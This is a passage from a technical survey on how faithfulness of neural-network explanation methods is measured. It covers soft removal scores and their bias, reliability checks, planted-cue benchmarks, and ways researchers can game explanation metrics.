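$$P(v \mid x_{\setminus i}) \propto P(v \mid \text{text before } i)\; P(\text{text after } i \mid \text{text before } i,\, v)$$

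A score is positive if the token made the response more likely than the average substitute would have, and negative if it made the response less likely. When one small Llama model received a passage and a question, part of the label "Passage" got a negative score, and the preferred substitute suggested "Sentence". The model's original response was muddled, but it answered clearly after the researchers changed the label to "Sentence".

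They also replaced each prompt token with its most likely substitutes and regenerated the response. The model produced the original response less often when the replaced token had a large score, even though they had computed the scores without generating any new text. This is some evidence that re-scoring a fixed response also predicts what happens when the model writes a new one.

As Pham and colleagues found with Kim and colleagues' version, an easily guessed token gets a score near zero, however much the model relies on it. Shilpika and colleagues observed that tokens with scores near zero mostly had few plausible substitutes, and treat this as a sign of a well-trained model. It also means that one cannot tell from a low score whether a token is irrelevant or predictable.

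They used infidelity, normalised AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare their scores with those of five other methods, including LIME and leave-one-out, on six models and seven prompts. In most cases their method did better than the others or came close. Seven prompts are very few, the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and the comparison did not include a random ranking. The method also needs far more computation than most, because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position in the prompt.

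### Soft removal

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, by Zhao and Aletras, proposes soft removal as an alternative to deleting whole tokens, partly to avoid off-distribution inputs. The tester randomly sets some of the numbers in each token's vector to zero, keeping a share roughly equal to the token's relevance score. A token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers.

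Zhao and Shan (2024) applied soft removal to models that generate text in *ReAGent*. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) describe a version that makes one random choice per token, keeping the token's whole vector with probability equal to its score *s_i* and otherwise removing all of it. The expected share of the vector that remains is the same in both versions.

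To avoid choosing a single output token, the test compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after removal. If these are *p_v* and *q_v*, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2}$$

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Let *H*₀ be the distance when every input vector is zero, *H*_keep the distance when each token stays with probability *s_i*, and *H*_remove the distance when it stays with probability 1 − *s_i*. The two scores are

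$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher scores are better for both soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, whereas lower scores are better for ordinary sufficiency. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1 if removing part of the text changes the output more than zeroing all of it does.

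Zhao and Shan used these scores to evaluate their own explanation method, which replaces tokens with alternatives from a second language model. Their method came first in 17 of 18 averaged comparisons and tied in the other. *Noiser* (2025) later added the two soft scores together to rank explanation methods for language models.

### Why high average scores had an advantage

Huang and Chan noticed that soft removal rewards explanations for giving high scores, whichever tokens get them. The expected share of tokens that remain in the sufficiency test is just the average relevance score:

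$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

An explanation can score close to 1 on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests without distinguishing any token from any other. If it gives every token a score of 0.99, the sufficiency test keeps nearly the whole text and the comprehensiveness test removes nearly all of it.

The effect was large in practice. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the six established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for the best established method.

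*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each soft score by the score of a random ranking. If two methods share the same random baseline, the division scales both equally, so the one with higher average scores keeps its advantage.

The correction is to raise every relevance score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

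$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one explanation gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.16 words on average and the second keeps 1.8, or 45% of the four. For a target of 0.45, the first needs α = 0.5, which replaces each score with its square root and so produces the second set of scores. The two explanations then get the same result.

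Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, average the results of 15 random removals at each target, and report the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, the target is the share of tokens to remove. A score of zero stays zero when raised to a power, so an explanation with many zeros may be unable to reach the higher targets unless the tester first adds a small amount to each score.

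### Results on Llama and Mistral

The study tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on film-review sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. It also introduced an explanation method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The table shows averages over five datasets, and higher values are better.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
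|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | **0.467** | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | **0.467** | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.505** | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
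| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | **0.919** | 0.454 | **0.520** |

No method was clearly best on sufficiency. All of them beat the random scores, and most had very similar scores. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each token's representation inside the network, did not consistently outperform the others, although it took about 45 seconds per film review on Llama, compared with 0.6 seconds for a plain gradient.

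Grad-ELLM came first on comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead is fragile. On Llama, the lead comes entirely from the yes-or-no questions, where removing part of the input changed the output more than zeroing all of it, and Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT all have higher averages over the other four datasets. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan also picked the number of network layers that gave Grad-ELLM the best results on these same scores, which could easily account for a lead this small.

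Several methods did no better than random scores on comprehensiveness with Mistral. Huang and Chan show the full curves for Llama on one sentiment dataset, where explanations beat random scores mainly when the target was above 0.5. They don't know whether this is because the model needs more context before the right words can help, or because the explanations rank their top words badly.

ReAGent did poorly after the correction, despite its nearly perfect record in Zhao and Shan's own test. The original scores may have been biased in its favour. But Huang and Chan used different models and, to save time, fewer replacements, which could also explain the difference.

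They also ran hard deletion and insertion tests on the classification tasks, counting how often the predicted label changed. Attention had the best deletion score on Mistral, and Value Zeroing had the best on Llama. Grad-ELLM did worse on insertion than most of the other methods. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention ranked first on soft sufficiency and a close second on comprehensiveness.

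Removing a token also changes how the model distributes its attention over the remaining ones. Huang and Chan separated this effect from the loss of the token's content by running a second version of the soft test that reused the attention weights from the intact text. In this version, the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT beat attention on sufficiency for both the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Huang and Chan conclude that some tokens with high attention weights have little effect on the output, as Serrano and Smith also found when they erased attention weights in much smaller networks.

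## Checking whether the test itself can be trusted

Soft removal rewards explanations whose scores are high on average, a flaw that comparing explanation methods alone would probably not have revealed. To find such flaws, researchers can check whether a removal test's results are consistent and match answers they planted in the data. They can also try to get a good test result with an explanation that doesn't deserve one.

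### Measures from psychological testing

Psychologists, who often have to measure things they cannot observe directly, call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and reliable if its results are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that nobody can check the validity of a removal score without knowing the true relevance of each pixel. Reliability is easier to check, and an unreliable score cannot be valid, but showing that a score is reliable does not prove that it is valid.

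In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each explanation method is a test, and each image is a rater who administers all of them. This gives three questions about a removal score:

- Inter-rater reliability: does the score rank the explanation methods in the same order on every image?
- Inter-method reliability: do the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall on the same images?
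- Internal consistency: do different removal scores agree about the maps that one explanation method produces?

They tested this on a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images. The explanation methods were sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, an approximation of Shapley values, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that gives only positive scores. An edge detector, which ignores the network, served as a control. The removal scores were AOPC in both orders and the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the effect of changing only that pixel.

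Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the images agree on the ranking:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D_o* is the observed disagreement between the images, and *D_e* is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Removal score | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
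|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 steps | **0.48** | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 steps | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

All the values are well below 0.65. Including the edge detector raises alpha in the most-relevant-first test because it consistently ranks low there. In the least-relevant-first test, the edge detector ranks near the top, so the rankings are to some extent consistent across images but wrong.

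The threshold of 0.65 is stricter than it looks, however. Suppose a tester compares only two explanation methods, and the first beats the second on a share *p* of the images. With many images,

$$\alpha = (2p-1)^2.$$

If the first method does better on 60% of the images, alpha is only 0.04, yet over 10,000 images this lead could hardly be due to chance. For alpha to reach 0.65, the method would have to do better on about 90% of them. One method may also really be more faithful than another on some images and less faithful on others. A low alpha is therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking based on a single image, which is the use Tomsett and colleagues have in mind, but little reason to distrust an average over thousands of images.

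### When two scores disagree

Tomsett and colleagues found that the order of removal could reverse the ranking of methods. With the mean colour as the replacement, gradient times input came first in the most-relevant-first test and last in the least-relevant-first test, where the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. They give two reasons. Maps that resemble edges give low scores to large flat areas, and painting those areas in the mean colour removes little information. Methods with negative scores also did badly because the network was already almost certain about most images, so its output had little room to rise when evidence against the class was removed. On the 1,600 images with less confident predictions, these methods did better than removal in random order.

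They also correlated the two AOPC scores across images and found correlations from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for the Shapley approximation. Because a high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, a positive correlation means that images with better scores in one order tended to have worse scores in the other. This is probably because some predictions collapse after almost any change, which gives those images a high AOPC in both orders. Subtracting one area from the other, as the symmetric relevance gain does, should remove much of this shared effect.

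The same effect probably explains part of a result in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024). An image whose class probability stays high throughout will get a good insertion score and a bad deletion score from any explanation. Vandersmissen and Oramas tested eight explanation methods on ImageNet photographs and, for each method, correlated the insertion and deletion scores of individual images. After they adjusted the scores so that higher always meant better, the correlations on ResNet-50 were between −0.64 and −0.72. They conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation.

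Their stronger evidence comes from blurring the maps:

| Map | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | **0.059** |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 |
| RISE | **0.642** | 0.134 |

Blurring the maps improved insertion scores and worsened deletion scores for both gradient methods, so which score a map does well on can depend on whether it looks speckled or smooth. Song and colleagues had found that blurring also improves ROAR and ROAD scores.

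In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 scores, six of which test faithfulness by changing pixels. They applied the scores to nine explanation methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one. No two faithfulness scores had significantly correlated rankings in all three settings, but two measures of a map's concentration agreed almost perfectly in each.

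Stassin and colleagues also found that changing the replacement value changed the rankings of explanation methods. For pixel flipping on ResNet-50, the correlation between rankings with different fill colours was sometimes below 0.2. A version that removed patches of 14 by 14 pixels was much more stable, with correlations above 0.85. Vandersmissen and Oramas, however, report correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 between versions of the insertion and deletion tests. These correlations, like those Gevaert and colleagues report between replacements, compare images under a single explanation method, so they do not contradict the unstable rankings.

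The dummy maps should have ranked near the bottom, but no faithfulness score put all three there in every setting. Pixel flipping and its patch version ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. One score placed the central blob first on one dataset and last on another.

### Reliable for the wrong reason

A score can reach a high alpha without measuring anything useful. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) applied the same reliability checks to scores that don't require removing any part of the image. These scores use mosaics of four photographs, two of the target class and two of other classes, and check whether the relevance falls on the target photographs. The main score is the share of positive relevance that does. On ResNet50, its alpha was 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars, 0.71 for general ImageNet mosaics and 0.25 for two similar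 breeds of mountain dog. On VGG11, a smaller network, alpha never exceeded 0.56.

Another score from Fresz and colleagues divides the positive relevance on the target photographs by the total absolute relevance there. On the mountain dogs, this score had an alpha of 0.98, although the networks could barely tell the breeds apart. This is probably because some methods produce almost no negative relevance and so score highest on every image, whether or not their maps are right. Fresz and colleagues also note that a map marking only one pixel could get perfect scores and still be useless.

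### Planting the evidence

Researchers can check validity more directly if they build the data so that they know which inputs matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured solids. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what colour the large cube is, and chooses one of 28 answers. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that can involve comparing, counting or relating several objects. The program that generates the scenes and questions can also identify the exact pixels of the relevant objects. A heatmap does well if most of its relevance falls on those pixels.

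The network always receives an intact image of a familiar kind, so the off-distribution objection doesn't apply. Different questions about the same scene require different heatmaps, so a method that marks every object will fail. The objects often overlap or stand close together, which makes it harder for the network to recognise a shape by the empty space around it, the problem that made the handwritten "3" hard to check against an outline. The mask shows which objects a correct answer depends on, but the network may reach that answer in another way.

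In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) plant a cue in text data and then verify that the network uses it. They insert made-up tokens, "#0" and "#1", into copies of real texts and let the tokens determine the label, regardless of the original text. These copies make the training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the second, the token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the label. For the last two versions, they also add single special tokens to ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a token alone does not predict the label.

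They verify the cue with two networks. The one trained on the mixed data should label nearly all texts with a cue correctly, while an identical one trained on the original data should do no better than chance. For BERT and an LSTM on three datasets, the first network's accuracy was at least 99.7% and the second's was 50%. A good explanation should rank the planted tokens highest.

Some of the most popular versions of the explanation methods did badly even with simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked remarkably well on BERT. Details such as the replacement baseline, or whether a method explains the logit or the probability, could significantly affect how well a method did.

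A network may not use a planted feature if the original image already predicts the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore first reassigns the labels, which weakens their link to the original image, and then adds a feature, such as a watermark, that predicts the new labels. If two equally common labels were assigned completely at random, a network could not exceed 50% accuracy using the original image alone, so one that reached 95% would have to be using the watermark.

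*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares the scores that explanation methods give to features between pairs of networks or pairs of inputs for which the features' relative importance is known. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to features that mattered little.

### Would a removal test find the planted cue?

Most of these studies use planted evidence instead of removal scores, so they provide little direct evidence about whether the two kinds of test would lead to the same choice of explanation methods. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* reports that its results sometimes contradict earlier comparisons, but those comparisons also used different images and networks.

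The text experiment shows how a removal test could miss a cue that the network certainly uses. In the two film-review datasets, the cue sets the label at random, so it matches the review's sentiment about half the time. The network also classifies ordinary reviews with at least 87% accuracy, so if the tester deletes a token meaning "positive" from a favourable review, the network can still rely on the favourable words. The output will usually change little, and an explanation that correctly ranked the token first will get a poor score. If the token contradicts the review, deleting it should reverse the prediction, and the same explanation will get an excellent score.

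Anyone testing with planted cues should therefore run removal tests on the contradictory texts. Bastings and colleagues also built such a test set, and their results, which don't involve removal, hardly changed.

Erasure failed on one task with a known answer. When a tiny LSTM subtracted one number from another, erasure assigned most of the relevance to irrelevant inputs.

### Do planted cues resemble real evidence?

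Vandersmissen and Oramas object that results on artificial data may not carry over to realistic settings. Tomsett and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tried to create images with known answers, based on puzzles from tests of human visual reasoning. This restricted them to very simple models, and the results did not predict what they later found with a more complex network. *AttributionLab* (2023), which proposes a fully synthetic test environment, concedes that its settings may look primitive next to real data but defends them as a controlled laboratory for examining a method before anyone relies on it.

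A made-up token that predicts the label perfectly is easy for an explanation method to find. Real evidence is often spread over many words that partly repeat one another, as in the newsgroup posts that kept their label until the tester had deleted much of the text. A method that finds a single decisive token may still describe this kind of evidence badly.

Real classifiers do learn simple cues, however. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". They also mix planted and ordinary texts so that the network has to learn both simple and complex patterns. If a method fails to find planted cues, that is thus strong evidence against using it to look for shortcuts. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on texts without such cues.

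### Minimal pairs inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) applied a similar check to a model's internal features. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, then scored the features with Shapley values (SHAP) and gradient methods.

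To create cases with known answers, the researchers edited 100 sentences in each of two ways: deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence, or adding a clause with a clear sentiment to the end of a neutral one. They then checked whether the explanation methods gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen others. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

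| Edit | SHAP score for each sentence | Weights of the sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentiment clause | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deleted sentiment word | 0.520 | 0.503 |

SHAP detected the effect of the added clauses but not of the deletions, even though the language model's output moved in the right direction for 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and conclude that these methods detect the presence of an influence better than its absence.

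The position of the edit may also explain the result. The features were read only at the last token of each sentence. An added clause changes that token directly, while a deleted word may be much further back. A fairer comparison would add and delete the same clause at the end of the sentence.

They also changed the activation of each of 116 features and measured the effect on the language model. The sizes of these effects correlated with the scores from SHAP or the gradient methods at 0.28 or lower, while the methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. Part of the gap may arise because the scores explain the sentiment classifier, whereas the effects were measured on the language model.

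### Raising a score without changing the explanation

A score can also become unreliable when someone tries to improve it. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically improved models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing their predictions or explanations on normal test texts. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

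The method works because a full text, the explanation alone and the text without the explanation look quite different. In a simplified case, a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and 0.90 after the tester deletes the explanation, so comprehensiveness is 0.05. Someone then adds a component that recognises texts with the explanation missing and makes the classifier return 0.10 for them. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.85, although the classifier's output stays the same for any text a user would submit.

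This trick changes the model, so it poses little danger when comparing explanation methods on one fixed model. It is a serious problem for leaderboards that compare models, and for claims that a new training method makes models easier to explain. The same effect can occur unintentionally, since any training that affects how a model handles incomplete texts can shift the scores.

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X, a separate evaluator, to catch selectors that encode the answer, but it is vulnerable too. Hsia and colleagues could raise its scores arbitrarily with a simple method that encodes the label.

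### Training an explainer on the test

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, April 2026) presented AHA, a network trained directly on the deletion and insertion scores. It takes an image and a class and produces a heatmap in one pass. The training loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area.

Sorting pixels by relevance gives no useful gradients for training, because a small change in a score either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking. It compares each region's score with evenly spaced target values, one for each rank, and assigns the region partly to several ranks. Adding up the assignments for the first *k* ranks gives a soft mask, which partly hides regions near the cut-off. The classifier's output on the masked images then provides a gradient for improving the heatmap.

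Schinagl and colleagues expected the explainer to exploit weaknesses of the classifier if it selected individual pixels. They therefore ranked square regions, varied the size and position of the grid at random, and penalised isolated peaks. Fong and Vedaldi had taken similar precautions after their search produced masks with disruptive swirls.

The table shows results for a vision transformer on 50,000 ImageNet images, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. TIS removes random sets of tokens, and MDA searches for the order of patches that gives the best deletion and insertion scores for each image. The average drop is the percentage of the output lost when the tester multiplies the image by the heatmap. AHA does not train on this measure.

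| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Average drop (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 84.3% | **0.014** |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 48.7% | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | **11.2%** | 1.17 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra training steps on each test image | **0.121** | **0.649** | **0.527** | 12.5% | 0.55 |

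AHA's main advantage is speed. It got the best combined score only after three extra training steps on the image under test, and TIS still did slightly better on the average drop. MDA did much worse on the average drop, partly because that measure depends on the heatmap's brightness as well as the order of its values.

Whether such training is legitimate depends on what the explanation is for. If a user wants to know which regions to remove to change the output fastest, the score defines the goal, so it is legitimate to train an explainer to optimise it. Optimised masks and exhaustive searches for the best removal order have the same aim. If the user wants to know what the network relies on in normal images, the score is only a proxy, and training on it also rewards exploiting the proxy's errors. Schinagl and colleagues accept that deletion and insertion are proxies with known weaknesses.

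In either case, a good score on the same test no longer counts as independent evidence. AHA is also reported to do well on ROAD and on a test of how well the heatmaps outline objects. But ROAD is another removal test, and the outlining test measures something else. AHA uses a large, separately trained vision network to produce its heatmaps, so their sharp outlines may come from that network's ability to recognise objects. Better checks would be to plant cues away from the object and to test whether heatmaps trained for a different classifier score just as well.

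### Maps that ignore the network

A random map is easy to beat in many tests, but a blob in the centre can look like a good explanation because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In July 2026, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues tested explanation maps for a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. Their paper, *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, compared 15 explanation methods with three maps made without using the detector: random noise, a central blob and an edge map.

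Each map was scored on 200 photographs with a local AI edit, by how well its ranking separated the pixels in the edited region from the rest. A perfect map scores 1.

| Map | Overlap with the edited region | Deletion advantage over random, edited photographs | Deletion advantage over random, fully generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.170 | – | – |
| Central blob | 0.462 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
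| Edge map | 0.380 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Their combined region method | 0.466 | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. For overlap, the blob is a much stricter baseline than the random map. Occlusion scores well above the random map but well below the blob, and the combined method only matches the blob. The blob did even better on the eight photographs with the largest edits, scoring 0.925 against 0.743 for the combined method, because a very large edit almost has to cover the centre.

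In the deletion test, the blob never clearly beat the random map, and on fully generated images it did worse, perhaps because the traces of generation are spread over the whole picture. Kuturin and colleagues therefore require a method to beat the best trivial map on each measure. For deletion they used the random map, although the blob's average was slightly higher on the edited photographs. One of the twelve methods that beat the random map there did so by only 0.045, barely more than the blob's 0.037.

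A blob can also get a good deletion score for a legitimate reason. If the network relies on an object in the centre, removing the centre should lower the output, so the score may have been working correctly when Stassin and colleagues' blob ranked well on one dataset. But if an explanation method only matches the blob's score, that score doesn't show that the method found anything a tester couldn't have guessed without looking at the network.

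The result also depended on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and with that version no map beat the random one. The measured advantage of the region methods changed sign when Kuturin and colleagues replaced blur with the mean colour, still using the earlier version. They did not repeat this check on the final detector, so the deletion results in the table apply only to blur.
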